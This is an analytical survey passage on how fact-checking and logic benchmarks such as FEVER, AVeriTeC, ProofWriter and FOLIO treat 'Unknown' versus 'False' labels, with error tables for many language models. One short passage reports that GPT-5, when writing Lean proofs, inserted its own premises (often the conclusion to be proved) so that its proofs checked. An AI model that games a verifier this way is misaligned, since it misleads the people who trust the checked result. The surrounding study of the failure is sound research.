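Aly and colleagues give the example "Shakira is Canadian". Wikipedia calls Shakira a Colombian singer and mentions no connection with Canada. A person can have two nationalities, so the strict answer is Unknown. The researchers found this verdict unnatural, so they told annotators to choose Refuted if the claim would mislead them, given the evidence.

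This is close to a local closed-world assumption. It treats an article about a singer as complete on nationality, but not on everything. If Shakira owned a bicycle, few readers would expect the article to mention it or feel misled by the omission. The label now depends on what each annotator expects from Wikipedia. Aly and colleagues concede that this leaves more room for ambiguity, but they report very high agreement between annotators who had marked the same evidence.

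Only 5% of FEVEROUS claims are Unknown, compared with 26% in FEVER. The new rule probably explains some of the drop. How annotators wrote the claims must also explain some of it, because one claim in every three had to be supported or refuted, and annotators could choose freely for the others.

Answering Refuted for "Shakira is Canadian" is correct on FEVEROUS but is an unknown-to-false error under FEVER's rule. However, FEVER's own labels sometimes follow the looser standard. One FEVER claim describes *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as a horror film, and the recorded evidence describes it as science fiction. The gold label is Refuted, even though a film can be both. When Pavlíček and colleagues tested a model on this claim, it answered Not Enough Info and was marked wrong. A model trained on many such items would learn to treat a different description as a denial.

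### Why it can pay never to answer Unknown

AVeriTeC, published in 2023, pairs real-world claims with evidence from the web. It has a fourth label for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. In the development set, 61.0% of claims are Refuted, 24.4% Supported, 7.6% Conflicting and 7.0% Not Enough Evidence.

Malon (2024), in *Multi-hop Evidence Pursuit Meets the Web*, describes an entry to that year's AVeriTeC competition. The system searched the web, asked follow-up questions about whatever was still missing, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o give the verdict. Malon compared a prompt offering all four labels with one offering only Supported and Refuted, on 200 development claims:

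| | Four labels | Two labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 41.5% | 75.0% |
| F1, Supported | .486 | .716 |
| F1, Refuted | .593 | .841 |
| F1, Not Enough Evidence | .148 | 0 |
| F1, Conflicting | .069 | 0 |

Malon entered the two-label version, having decided that another label was always the better guess.

There is no table of which labels GPT-4o confused, but the totals give some indication. With two labels, it got 150 claims right, all of them Supported or Refuted. With four labels, it got only 83 right, so it lost at least 67 correct answers on Supported and Refuted claims. Some of those answers may have switched between Supported and Refuted, but most probably moved to the two new labels. If so, GPT-4o's main problem was calling the evidence missing or mixed too readily.

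Simple arithmetic shows why a rare class makes this so costly. Let p be the share of Unknown claims and r the model's recall on them. Let f be the share of settled claims that it wrongly calls Unknown, and a its accuracy on those claims if it has to choose another label. Leaving the Conflicting class aside, allowing the answer Unknown raises accuracy only if:

p × r > (1 − p) × f × a

The option to answer "Unknown" can raise a model's accuracy on a balanced test but lower it on AVeriTeC, where only 7% of claims are Unknown. Suppose a model recognizes 60% of Unknown claims, and would get 80% of the true or false claims it wrongly labels Unknown right if it had to choose between true and false. If a third of all claims are Unknown, the

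option improves its accuracy as long as it mislabels fewer than 37.5% of the true or false claims this way. On AVeriTeC, that limit drops to 5.6%.

A label's rarity also lowers its F1. Pavlíček and colleagues ran their own system on 100 AVeriTeC claims, of which 7 were Not Enough Evidence. The system gave that answer 30 times, correctly for 6 of the 7 and wrongly for 24 other claims. Its recall was 86%, but its F1 works out to only .32 because of those 24 errors. Malon's F1 of .148 therefore doesn't prove that GPT-4o missed most Unknown claims, let alone that it called them false.

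Pavlíček and colleagues' system was 65% accurate on these claims, one point below a program that always answers Refuted. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the recall on each label, was 57.6%, compared with 25% for that program. Pavlíček and colleagues also note that no system in the second AVeriTeC competition, in 2025, scored above 0.1 on either rare class. Some teams may have avoided those labels on purpose, and others may have tried to predict them and failed, but the scores look much the same in both cases.

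### More evidence, fewer Unknowns

In their main experiment, Pavlíček and colleagues tested what happens when a system has more to read. They used 193 claims, split about equally among the three labels, from FEVER and FEVER 2.0, a follow-up with claims written to trick systems. Qwen 3.5, an open model with 9 billion parameters, classified each claim using at most eight passages.

In one condition, the system searched a small store of about 50 passages that annotators had marked as evidence for the claims in the test. In the other, it searched a full copy of Wikipedia, with 20.8 million passages. The number of correct answers changed almost entirely on the Unknown claims:

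| Claims | Small store | Full Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER, settled (66) | 57 | 56 |
| FEVER, Unknown (34) | 24 | 6 |
| FEVER 2.0, settled (62) | 44 | 45 |
| FEVER 2.0, Unknown (31) | 25 | 8 |

The small store contained nothing on the subject of 39 of the 65 Unknown claims, and the system got only one of these wrong. For the other 26, the store held sentences about a closely related claim, and the system got 15 of these wrong. The full Wikipedia has pages on all these subjects, so it leaves no easy cases like the first 39. DeBERTa's results on random passages and near-misses follow the same pattern.

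With the full Wikipedia, the system made 51 errors on Unknown claims, answering Supported or Refuted in 48 cases and giving no usable answer in 3. Pavlíček and colleagues don't say how many of the 48 answers were Refuted, so the unknown-to-false rate could be anywhere from zero to 74%. They also didn't check whether the passages justified any of these verdicts. FEVER's annotators could have missed evidence that a search of 20 million passages turned up, but this would have to be very common to explain such a large fall. On 714 further claims, again with the full Wikipedia, the system got 67 of the 238 Unknown ones right.

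The system also made the opposite error, answering Not Enough Info on 34 of the 215 Supported or Refuted claims across FEVER, FEVER 2.0 and AVeriTeC when it used the small stores. In 33 of these cases, the model had been given all the annotated evidence.

The system's rules, rather than the model, produced 18 of those 33 answers by replacing verdicts that failed certain checks with Not Enough Info. One FEVER claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honoring workers' contributions. The model correctly reasoned that the evidence refuted this, but wrote "supported" in the verdict field. A rule then found no supporting passage and changed the answer to Not Enough Info. Another rule, meant for claims about what somebody said, overrode the verdict on "35% of revenue goes to states" because it treated "states" as a verb. Someone counting errors from the final answers alone would attribute these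 to the model's caution.

The remaining 15 were the model's own, and some are arguable. In four AVeriTeC cases, the evidence showed that the claim came from a satirical or fake news site. The gold label was Refuted, but the model answered that the passages contained nothing about the event itself. A fact-checker would reasonably call such a claim false. Under the logical definition, however, the model's answer is correct, because a claim's origin on a satirical site doesn't entail that the claim is false.

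Pavlíček and colleagues also gave identical passages to ten models from eight families. Depending on the model, between 17 and 82 of the 215 settled claims ended as Not Enough Info, and most of these answers came from the models themselves. Larger models did not give this answer less often. Qwen models with 27 and 122 billion parameters gave it on 37 and 28 claims, compared with 17 for the 9-billion-parameter version. The researchers did not check that the passages were sufficient to settle the claims, so some of these answers may have been right.

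### A prompt that forbids reading silence as denial

The distinction between Refuted and Unknown matters most when few claims are refuted. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had language models write roughly 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory and used a smaller model, GPT-4.1 nano, to check samples claim by claim. For articles by GPT-5 mini on subjects that Wikipedia covers, the checker labeled 68.4% of claims supported, 1.2% refuted and 30.5% as having insufficient evidence. If it had labeled 4% of the insufficient-evidence claims refuted instead, the measured rate of falsehood would have doubled.

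Their prompt therefore allows "refuted" only when the evidence contains a positive statement that is logically incompatible with the claim. Claims about anything the evidence doesn't mention must be labeled "insufficient" and, in capitals in the prompt, never "refuted". In the prompt's examples, the claim that a school was founded in 1920 is refuted if the evidence gives the year as 1850, but the evidence is insufficient if it includes only that the school is in Paris and offers art programs. By this standard, "Shakira is Canadian" would also be labeled "insufficient", contrary to FEVEROUS.

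The checker still sometimes broke the rule, so a program searched its explanations for phrases such as "does not mention" and changed the verdict from refuted to insufficient when it found one. This affected 2.3% of refuted verdicts. The program could also change a correct verdict, because an explanation could correctly say that the evidence gives 1850 as the founding date and does not mention 1920.

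A human expert then reviewed 99 verdicts, 33 of each kind, and agreed with 94% of the insufficient verdicts, 88% of the supported and 82% of the refuted. Saeed and Razniewski say that disagreements over refuted verdicts are typically about whether the evidence contradicts the claim or just fails to mention it. The true agreement on refuted verdicts may be lower than 82%. The 82% figure implies that the expert accepted 27 of them, but according to the published totals the expert chose "refuted" only 24 times, so one of the numbers must be wrong.

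Saeed and Razniewski believe that without the rule, a checker would treat missing evidence as contradiction and label too many claims false. That is plausible, but they report results only for the prompt that includes the rule, so the results don't show how much it helps.

### Training on evidence that has been removed

An instruction can't stop a model from using facts it learned in training. If the claim is "Queen is a British rock band formed in London" and the supporting passage is missing, a model may still answer Supported. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces REAL, a training method meant to prevent this.

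REAL uses every settled FEVER claim twice. The model first sees the full set of sentences and learns to give the right label and cite the evidence. It then sees the same sentences without the evidence and learns to answer Not Enough Info. Training minimizes the sum of two terms:

loss = −log P(correct label and evidence | claim, all sentences) − log P(Unknown, no evidence | claim, remaining sentences)

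FEVER's annotators marked enough sentences to settle each claim, but did not mark every sentence that could settle it. If only the marked sentences were removed, the remaining text could still settle the claim, and Unknown would be the wrong label. Deng and colleagues therefore used three language models to look for more evidence, and also removed any sentence that at least two of them picked.

To test the result, they let a model label a claim and cite its evidence, deleted the cited sentences, and asked again. If a₀ is the accuracy before the deletion and a₁ the accuracy after it, still measured against the original label, then:

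sensitivity to removal = 1 − a₁ / a₀

A model that always follows the evidence should score close to 100%. The results on FEVER for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from 2024, were:

| Version | Accuracy before removal | Sensitivity to removal |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 83.1% | 43.8% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 96.2% | 10.8% |
| REAL | 95.7% | 99.1% |

Standard fine-tuning made the model more accurate but much less sensitive to the evidence. Sensitivity can be low because a model cites the wrong sentence, so the right one remains when the cited sentence is deleted. That can't explain the gap between the two fine-tuned versions, because they found about the same share of the annotated evidence.

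The comparison favors REAL in one respect, because the standard version was never trained to answer Not Enough Info. Deng and colleagues left out all of FEVER's own claims with that label. Part of REAL's advantage may come simply from having been trained to give that answer. A version fine-tuned on ordinary Unknown claims would have been a stronger baseline.

The effect carried over to three datasets that the model had not trained on, with sensitivities between 92% and 96%. Before removal, REAL's accuracy was within about a point of standard fine-tuning's on SciFact and on Check-COVID, a set of pandemic claims. On Climate-FEVER, a set of climate claims, REAL scored 74.9% and standard fine-tuning 84.5%. All the claims in that test were settled, so REAL may have made the model answer Unknown too readily there, though the published scores don't separate this from other mistakes.

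The tests contained no claims with a gold label of Unknown, so they don't give an unknown-to-false rate. They measure whether the original verdict stays the same when its evidence is removed, counting Supported and Refuted together. They also cover only one kind of missing evidence, in which the decisive sentences are removed and the rest of the text stays. DeBERTa did not transfer what it learned from placeholders to near-misses, which is a reason to test REAL on passages from other documents before relying on it there.

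## ProofWriter, labelled under two assumptions

A fact-checker can rarely be sure that nothing on the web settles a claim, but in a computer-generated puzzle, a program can work out everything that follows from a few premises. ProofWriter, a widely used dataset of such puzzles, has a closed-world version, where statements that can't be proved or disproved count as false, and an open-world version, where they count as unknown. We can therefore see which labels depend on this choice.

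### Generated facts and rules

ProofWriter builds on RuleTaker, the true-or-false dataset by Clark and colleagues. Their program draws names and properties at random and combines them into 1 to 16 facts, such as "Bob is big", and 1 to 9 rules, such as "Big people are rough". It then applies the rules until nothing new follows, and records each conclusion's proof depth, the number of steps in its shortest proof. "Bob is big" has depth 0 because the text states it. "Bob is rough" has depth 1, and if all rough people are green, "Bob is green" has depth 2.

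Clark and colleagues trained RoBERTa on questions of depth 0 only, then tested it on deeper ones:

| Proof depth | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 57.9% | 34.3% | 20.4% | 10.2% | 11.2% |

Guessing would give about 50%. The model had apparently learned to treat anything the text doesn't state as false, so it would answer False to "Bob is green" and True to "Bob is not green". Both answers are wrong even in a closed world, because "Bob is green" can be proved. A model trained on questions of up to three steps was 97.6% accurate on five-step questions.

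### One theory, two sets of labels

Tafjord and colleagues illustrate ProofWriter with a theory that contains these facts and rules:

- Erin is young. Dave is white. Charlie is big. Charlie is blue.
- If someone is young and not kind then they are big.
- If someone is blue then they are kind.
- Kind people are young.
- If someone is big and young then they are quiet.

Applying the two versions' rules to the same statements gives these labels:

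| Statement | Closed world | Open world |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie is quiet | True | True |
| Charlie is not quiet | False | False |
| Dave is young | False | Unknown |
| Dave is not young | True | Unknown |
| Erin is big | True | Unknown |
| Erin is quiet | True | Unknown |

Charlie's labels don't change, because Charlie is blue, therefore kind, therefore young, and being both big and young makes Charlie quiet. Dave's labels follow the same pattern as those for Anne's height.

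Erin's labels are more surprising. The first rule applies to people who are young and not kind. In the closed-world version, Erin counts as not kind if there is no proof that Erin is kind. There is no such proof because nothing establishes that Erin is blue, so the first rule makes Erin big, and the last rule then makes Erin quiet. In the open-world version, the first rule needs a proof that Erin is not kind. There is none, so the rule doesn't apply and both statements stay Unknown.

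A model that applies the closed-world assumption to the open-world task will therefore answer True to "Erin is big". This unknown-to-true error has the same cause as answering False to "Dave is young", but counting only the False answers would miss it. Comparing plain and negated statements would also give a misleading result, unless the test separates the statements that depend on a "not" inside a rule.

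A new fact can also change a closed-world label from True to False. If we add "Erin is blue", Erin becomes kind, so the first rule no longer applies and "Erin is big" becomes False.

A closed-world program has to find everyone who is kind before it can use "not kind". This is impossible if the rules form a circle. For example, if we know nothing else about a person, the rules "anyone who is not kind is big" and "anyone who is not big is kind" allow either answer. Clark and colleagues meant to discard such theories, but a bug let a few through, and Tafjord and colleagues generated new theories for ProofWriter.

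Tafjord and colleagues trained T5, a language model with 11 billion parameters, on each version separately. When the model wrote the answer and proof in a single output, it was 99.6% accurate on the closed-world test and 99.7% on the open-world test. On the open-world questions that had no proof either way, it answered Unknown 99.4% of the time. A 2020 model could learn to use the Unknown label almost perfectly on puzzles like those in its training data.

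Neither Clark and colleagues nor Tafjord and colleagues measured transfer from closed-world to open-world training, so we can't tell from their results whether a model trained on the closed-world version would keep answering False to "Dave is young" after being told to use the open-world rule.

### The search behind an Unknown

To establish that "Erin is big" is Unknown, a reasoner can proceed as follows:

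1. Apply every rule to everyone. The only new fact is that Charlie is kind.
2. Apply the rules again. Charlie is young.
3. Apply them again. Charlie is quiet.
4. Apply them once more. Nothing new follows, so the list is complete.
5. Look for "Erin is big" in the list. It isn't there.
6. Look for "Erin is not big". It isn't there either, so the answer is Unknown.

A second version of ProofWriter's model works this way and generates one conclusion at a time until it outputs "None". The closed-world procedure differs only in the answer it gives when neither statement is in the list.

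A reasoner asked whether Charlie is quiet can stop after the third step, and its proof can be checked by verifying three inferences. Checking an answer of Unknown requires making sure that the search overlooked nothing, because missing a single inference can lead the reasoner to answer Unknown when the correct answer is True or False.

Another way to justify an Unknown is to describe two situations that both fit the premises. In one, Erin is young and kind but not big. In the other, Erin is young, big and quiet but not kind. Neither breaks a rule, so the premises don't determine whether Erin is big. Such situations are easy to check but can be hard to find. *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (2021) explains that deciding whether any situation fits a RuleTaker theory is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

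The two justifications can also disagree. Suppose we add "Erin is not big" to the open-world theory. Erin must now be kind, since a young person who wasn't kind would be big. But ProofWriter applies rules only from condition to conclusion, so it finds no proof that Erin is kind and labels the statement Unknown. The bald eagle item described earlier was mislabeled, apparently for the same reason. On these questions, a stronger reasoner can give the correct answer and be marked wrong.

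### Leaving out the Unknowns

In *Selection-Inference*, Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022) avoided the problem by removing the Unknown items. They had a language model alternate between selecting relevant premises and drawing one conclusion from them. They used the open-world version of ProofWriter because its True and False answers both come with proofs, which served as worked examples. Unknown answers have no such proofs, and justifying one would have meant listing every possible conclusion.

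Their method also stopped after as many steps as the question's proof depth, for example three steps for a question of depth 3. An Unknown item has no proof, so it has no proof depth to determine when the method should stop.

Filtering out the Unknown items also hides how the system would have labeled them. Creswell and colleagues labeled a statement True if it matched one of the system's conclusions, and False otherwise. If the system drew only correct conclusions, an Unknown statement would match none of them and would always be labeled False. The scoring rule would cause this unknown-to-false error, whatever the language model itself would have answered.

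After fine-tuning on ProofWriter, the system was 79% accurate on the remaining questions. If a third of the test had been Unknown items, the same scoring rule would have got them all wrong, lowering accuracy to about 53%.

### Handing the search to a prover

Other systems keep the Unknown items and use a conventional program to find the answer or check the proof. In *Logic-LM* (2023), a language model translates the problem into a formal language, a solver computes the answer, and an interpreter puts it back into words. *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) uses the theorem prover Prover9 as the solver and takes a majority vote over ten translations. *LeanReasoner* (Jiang, Fonseca and Cohen, 2024) uses Lean, a programming language that checks proofs, with a model trained to search for the proofs.

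LeanReasoner turns each statement H into two theorems, H and ¬H, and answers Unknown if it can prove neither. But a proof attempt can fail either because no proof exists or because the search ended too early. Jiang and colleagues limited each search to three minutes.

A system that never proved anything would therefore have perfect recall on Unknown items and 33% accuracy on a balanced test. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that errors in translation or proof still earn full marks when the gold label is Unknown.

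They compared three approaches on 600 ProofWriter questions of depth 5, with equal numbers of each label, and on the 204 FOLIO items:

| Method | ProofWriter | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 68.1% | 70.6% |
| Logic-LM | 79.3% | 74.5% |
| LeanReasoner | 98.3% | 82.6% |

"Chain of thought" here means that GPT-4 reasoned in ordinary language before answering. LeanReasoner had an advantage because Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned it on 100 ProofWriter proofs and 27 FOLIO proofs.

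Most of Logic-LM's errors on ProofWriter came from its solver's search. On a sample of 100 questions, its translations were right 98% of the time, but its answers were right only 74% of the time. Jiang and colleagues found that the solver struggled when it had several paths to follow and some led into loops.

### When the translation loses a premise

On FOLIO, whose sentences are more natural, translation is a bigger problem. In one item, Tom's license plate begins with 35, plates beginning with 35 don't begin with 34, and plates not beginning with 34 are not from Istanbul, so "Tom's license plate is from Istanbul" is False. In LINC, GPT-3.5 translated the rule about 35 so that it applied only to license plates, but never stated that Tom's plate was a license plate. Prover9 therefore couldn't apply the rule, proved neither the statement nor its negation, and returned Unknown.

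A system that answered False after any failed proof would have been right about Tom's plate, but only by luck. The same kind of loss can affect a true statement. GPT-4 translated "Nazi German politician" as a single property, so Prover9 could not conclude that the man was German. The pipeline answered Unknown, whereas a closed-world system would have answered False.

Olausson and colleagues compared LINC with chain of thought, using GPT-4 for both, on 182 FOLIO items that remained after they removed 22 faulty ones:

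| | Chain of thought | LINC |
|---|---|---|
| Answered True | 32% | 24% |
| Answered False | 27% | 17% |
| Answered Unknown | 41% | 57% |
| Gave an error | – | 2% |
| Share of True and False answers that were correct | 81% | 93% |
| Share of settled items answered correctly | 75% | 60% |

Overall accuracy was similar, at 75.3% for chain of thought and 72.5% for LINC. The percentages imply that about 116 items were labelled True or False and about 66 were labelled Unknown. Chain of thought wrongly answered True or False on roughly 16 of the Unknown items, while LINC did so on at most 3. But LINC wrongly answered Unknown on about 41 of the items labelled True or False, compared with about 25 for chain of thought.

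Some of GPT-4's errors with chain of thought seem to follow a closed-world rule. Asked whether platypuses are reptiles, it wrote that the premises contained no evidence for this and concluded that the statement was false. It gave the same reasoning for "Space is a vampire". However, both statements are also false in reality, so background knowledge from training may have made GPT-4 more likely to answer False. A made-up property, like those in ProofWriter, would be a better test.

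GPT-4 also made unknown-to-true errors. In one story, students with an F1 visa must apply for a work permit, and Mike must apply for one. GPT-4 concluded that Mike had an F1 visa, which doesn't follow, because students with other visas might have to apply too.

### Newer models

Stronger models still wrongly answer Unknown. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, had two 2025 reasoning models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, write both the translation and the Lean proof for 203 FOLIO items. Over three runs, GPT-5 gave 21 wrong True or False answers, 13 on Unknown items and 8 that called a false statement True. It never called a true statement False. The reported accuracy implies about 67 further errors, in which GPT-5 answered Unknown when the correct answer was True or False. It attempted Unknown items roughly 200 times and answered False in at most about 6% of those attempts.

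In another condition, the models had to finalize the translation before writing the proof. GPT-5's wrong True or False answers on Unknown items rose from 13 to 90, and DeepSeek-R1's from 12 to 55. GPT-5 often added its own premises when writing the proof, most often the conclusion it was trying to prove. DeepSeek-R1 rarely did this, and its errors came from the translation. Lean checks whether a proof follows from its premises, so it can't detect that a premise was never in the story.

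On ProofWriter itself, recent models make few errors of any kind. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, tested four models of 2025 on 600 questions of depth 5. Their main results give overall accuracy without separating the labels, but this still sets a limit on the unknown-to-false rate. If a third of the questions are Unknown, as in Jiang and colleagues' 600, the rate is highest when every error is a False answer to one of those 200:

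| Model | Accuracy, chain of thought | Accuracy, with solver | Highest possible unknown-to-false rate, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.60% | 98.66% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.40% | 98.66% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.87% | 98.61% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.43% | 98.66% | 10.7% |

The true rates are probably lower, since some of the errors must fall on settled items. Translation failures didn't inflate the number of Unknowns in the solver column, because Wang and colleagues chose one of the three labels at random when a translation was unreadable.

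They then generated harder puzzles, with proofs of up to 17 steps. Accuracy at 14 to 17 steps was 62% of its level at 1 to 2 steps with chain of thought, and 77% with a solver. The true drop may be larger, because Wang and colleagues tried to remove badly worded puzzles by discarding any on which a language model's answer disagreed with the solver's label. This also removes well-worded puzzles that the model got wrong. If the model tended to answer False to Unknown items, the filter would have deleted the puzzles that could show this tendency.

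## Sixteen models on FOLIO

ProofWriter's sentences are so artificial that a high score on them may not carry over to ordinary English. FOLIO uses the same three labels with stories that people wrote, and it translates every sentence into first-order logic, a notation for "all", "some", "and", "or" and "not". Its published results are unusually detailed and show how often each of sixteen models from 2023 and 2024 confused each pair of labels.

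### Stories with formulas attached

*FOLIO* (Schoelkopf, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes 487 stories and about 1,430 conclusions that students and researchers produced in 980 hours of work. They took ideas for 304 of the stories from random Wikipedia pages. For the other 183, a program chained together syllogisms, which are two-premise arguments such as "All M are P, all S are M, so all S are P". The writers then replaced the letters with people and situations from everyday life.

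To make the stories realistic, the team rewrote 39% of them for being inaccurate, opinionated or biased, and softened sweeping claims with phrases such as "that Dan knows". FOLIO's premises therefore mostly agree with what a model has learned about the world, unlike ProofWriter's, which don't describe anything real.

People without training in logic find the task hard. Computer science students who knew first-order logic agreed with 96% of the gold labels on the test set, while high school and community college students agreed with 62%.

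### Bonnie and the talent show

One Uncertain item, which Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, reprint with its formulas, is about the members of a club. In shortened form, its premises are:

1. Members who often perform in talent shows attend school events and are very engaged with them.
2. Every member either often performs in talent shows or is inactive and uninterested in the community.
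3. Members who chaperone high school dances are not students at the school.
4. All the inactive, uninterested members chaperone the dances.
5. Young members who want to further their education are students at the school.
6. Bonnie, a member, is either both engaged with school events and a student at the school, or neither.

The conclusion to judge is that Bonnie often performs in talent shows. Premise 6 leaves two possibilities:

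- Suppose Bonnie is engaged and a student. By premise 3 she doesn't chaperone dances, so by premise 4 she isn't inactive, and by premise 2 she performs. The conclusion is true.
- Suppose Bonnie is neither. By premise 1 she doesn't perform, so by premise 2 she is inactive, and by premise 4 she chaperones dances. This fits with her not being a student. The conclusion is false.

Both situations fit all six premises, so the answer is Uncertain.

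A closed-world reader would answer False because no premise puts Bonnie on stage. A reader who worked through only the second possibility would also answer False. Every step would be valid, but the reader would have made the mistake of stopping before considering the first possibility. Counting False answers doesn't distinguish these two readers.

The error can also appear as a "true" answer when the conclusion is negative. In another story, butterflies have thin antennae, moths are not butterflies, and Cerura vinula is a moth. These premises allow other insects to have thin antennae too, so it would be a mistake to infer that Cerura vinula doesn't have them. FOLIO's conclusion is "Cerura vinula does not have thin antennae", and GPT-4 answered True. This counts as an unknown-to-true error, but the same reasoning would have produced an unknown-to-false error if the conclusion had left out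 the "not".

### What the models answered

In *Autonomous Evaluation of LLMs for Truth Maintenance and Reasoning Tasks*, Karia, Bramblett and colleagues (2024) built a test of how well models translate between logic and English. They also ran models on FOLIO to see whether the two sets of scores were correlated. Their appendix gives the number of answers for each combination of gold label and model label.

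The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and then a verdict of True, False or Uncertain based on the premises, but it didn't explain when to choose Uncertain. Each model went through the items five times, and the counts pool all five runs. GPT-4o-mini's counts add up to 5,005, or 1,001 items per run (388 True, 289 False and 324 Uncertain). FOLIO's training set also has 1,001 items. If the items came from there, some models may have seen them with their labels during training, which would make the error rates too low.

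Karia and colleagues marked a response wrong if their program couldn't find a verdict in it. The totals show that these responses lowered a model's accuracy but don't appear in the table of confusions. Such responses made up about 10% of the total for Llama-3.2 1B, the smallest model, and about 3% or less for every other model.

On the items whose gold label is Uncertain, GPT-4o answered False 419 times, True 246 times and Uncertain 952 times. The table gives the percentage of each answer on these items for all sixteen models, with open models in order of size (in billions of parameters). The last column shows how often each model answered Uncertain when the gold label was True or False.

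| Model | False | True | Uncertain | Over-answers Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 16% | 76% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 30% | 51% | 19% | 8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini (4B) | 22% | 22% | 55% | 23% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 33% | 43% | 28% |
| Llama-3 8B | 26% | 30% | 45% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 22% | 28% | 50% | 21% |
| Granite-3.0 8B | 20% | 24% | 57% | 26% |
| Ministral 8B | 33% | 36% | 31% | 7% |
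| Gemma-2 9B | 18% | 24% | 58% | 23% |
| Phi-3-medium (14B) | 18% | 19% | 63% | 19% |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 17% | 17% | 66% | 13% |
| Yi-1.5 34B | 21% | 31% | 48% | 18% |
| Llama-3 70B | 20% | 26% | 54% | 11% |
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 38% | 27% | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% | 16% | 54% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 15% | 59% | 8% |

On Uncertain items, only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini clearly answered False more often than True. Phi-3.5-mini and Qwen-2.5 14B split their errors almost evenly between the two, and the other twelve models answered True more often. Together, the sixteen models gave 7,683 wrong True answers and 6,059 wrong False answers.

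The large counts make these percentages look more precise than they are. There are only 324 Uncertain questions, and the five answers to each are not independent. A rate of 26% could easily be five points higher or lower on another sample of stories. The gap between GPT-4o's two error rates is too large to be explained by this variation, but a difference of one or two points between models is not meaningful.

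Overall accuracy does not show these differences. GPT-4o-mini was 69% accurate and Llama-3 70B was 70% accurate, and they labeled the same share of Uncertain items correctly. But when they got those items wrong, GPT-4o-mini answered False about two-thirds of the time, while Llama-3 70B more often answered True.

### A general lean towards True

Some models may answer True more often because they are biased toward that answer on every kind of item. Schoelkopf and colleagues had already noticed this bias in GPT-4, which they prompted with eight examples, and in RoBERTa after training on FOLIO.

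Comparing the Uncertain items with the settled ones is one way to allow for this. GPT-4o answered False on 6.4% of gold-True items and 25.9% of gold-Uncertain items, a difference of 19.5 points. It answered True on 12.3% of gold-False items and 15.2% of gold-Uncertain items, a difference of 2.9 points. Removing the support for a statement therefore made GPT-4o much more likely to answer False, while removing the evidence against one barely changed how often it answered True.

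Llama-3 70B shows the same pattern, with differences of 14.5 and 7.7 points, even though True was its more common error. All the other models except Mistral 7B and Llama-3.2 1B show it too, although for Yi-1.5 34B the two differences are nearly equal. This is some evidence that a lack of support makes models more likely to answer False, and that a general tendency to answer True partly hides the effect.

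The comparison assumes that the three kinds of item are otherwise alike, which they may not be. GPT-4o got 86% of the True items right but 79% of the False ones. If the False items are harder, the second difference will look too small. Karia and colleagues also didn't separate plain conclusions from negated ones, so errors like the one about the moth count as True.

### What size changes

Models of different sizes from the same family give the fairest comparison, because their developers trained them in similar ways. Recall on Unknown was 45% for Llama-3 8B and 54% for Llama-3 70B. When the correct answer was Unknown, the larger model answered False less often by six points and True less often by four. It also wrongly answered Unknown less often, at 11% compared with 19%, so its higher recall didn't come just from choosing Unknown more often.

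The change was larger in the Qwen-2.5 family. The 1.5B model recognized 19% of Uncertain items and the 14B model 66%. Wrong True answers fell from 51% to 17% and wrong False answers from 30% to 17%. Because wrong True answers fell further, the False share of missed Unknowns rose from 37% to 51%. This rise does not mean that the larger model was more prone to read missing facts as false, since it gave fewer wrong False answers overall. It did over-answer Unknown slightly more often, at 13% compared with 8%.

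The smallest models' True answers probably have little to do with missing facts. Llama-3.2 1B answered True at similar rates whatever the correct label was, on 80% of the True items, 76% of the Uncertain items and 72% of the False items.

Size matters less between families than within them. Phi-3.5-mini, with about 4 billion parameters, recognized slightly more Uncertain items than Llama-3 70B, partly because it answered Uncertain more often. It gave that answer on 23% of settled items, twice the rate of the larger model. Yi-1.5 34B did worse on Uncertain items than both 14B models and four models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. OpenAI has not published the sizes of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, so GPT-4o's better results can't be attributed to scale.

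### The same stories in logical notation

If the models' errors came from the wording of the stories, replacing the sentences with formulas should remove most of them. Karia and colleagues ran this version too, with the same instructions:

| Model | False, sentences | False, formulas | True, sentences | True, formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 22% | 15% | 20% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% | 26% | 16% | 14% |
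| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 32% | 38% | 47% |
| Llama-3 8B | 26% | 25% | 30% | 42% |
| Llama-3 70B | 20% | 15% | 26% | 36% |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 30% | 24% | 51% | 52% |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 17% | 16% | 17% | 24% |

The unknown-to-false rate fell for fifteen of the sixteen models, but by no more than about five points. Thirteen models made unknown-to-true errors more often. English phrasing may therefore cause a few of the False answers, but the models still give most of them without it.

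The formulas still contain English words. A typical one includes the expression DrinkRegularly(x, coffee), which a model can connect with what it learned about coffee in training. A stricter test would replace these names with meaningless symbols.

Some formulas also fail to match the stories. In the original formulas for Bonnie's story, the premises use PerformOftenIn for performing in talent shows, but the conclusion uses Perform. A theorem prover treats these as unrelated, so it would return Unknown whatever the premises implied about Bonnie's performances. The gold label is correct here, but the formulas produce it for the wrong reason. Other mistakes in these formulas include "bonne" for "bonnie" and "Studen" for "Student".

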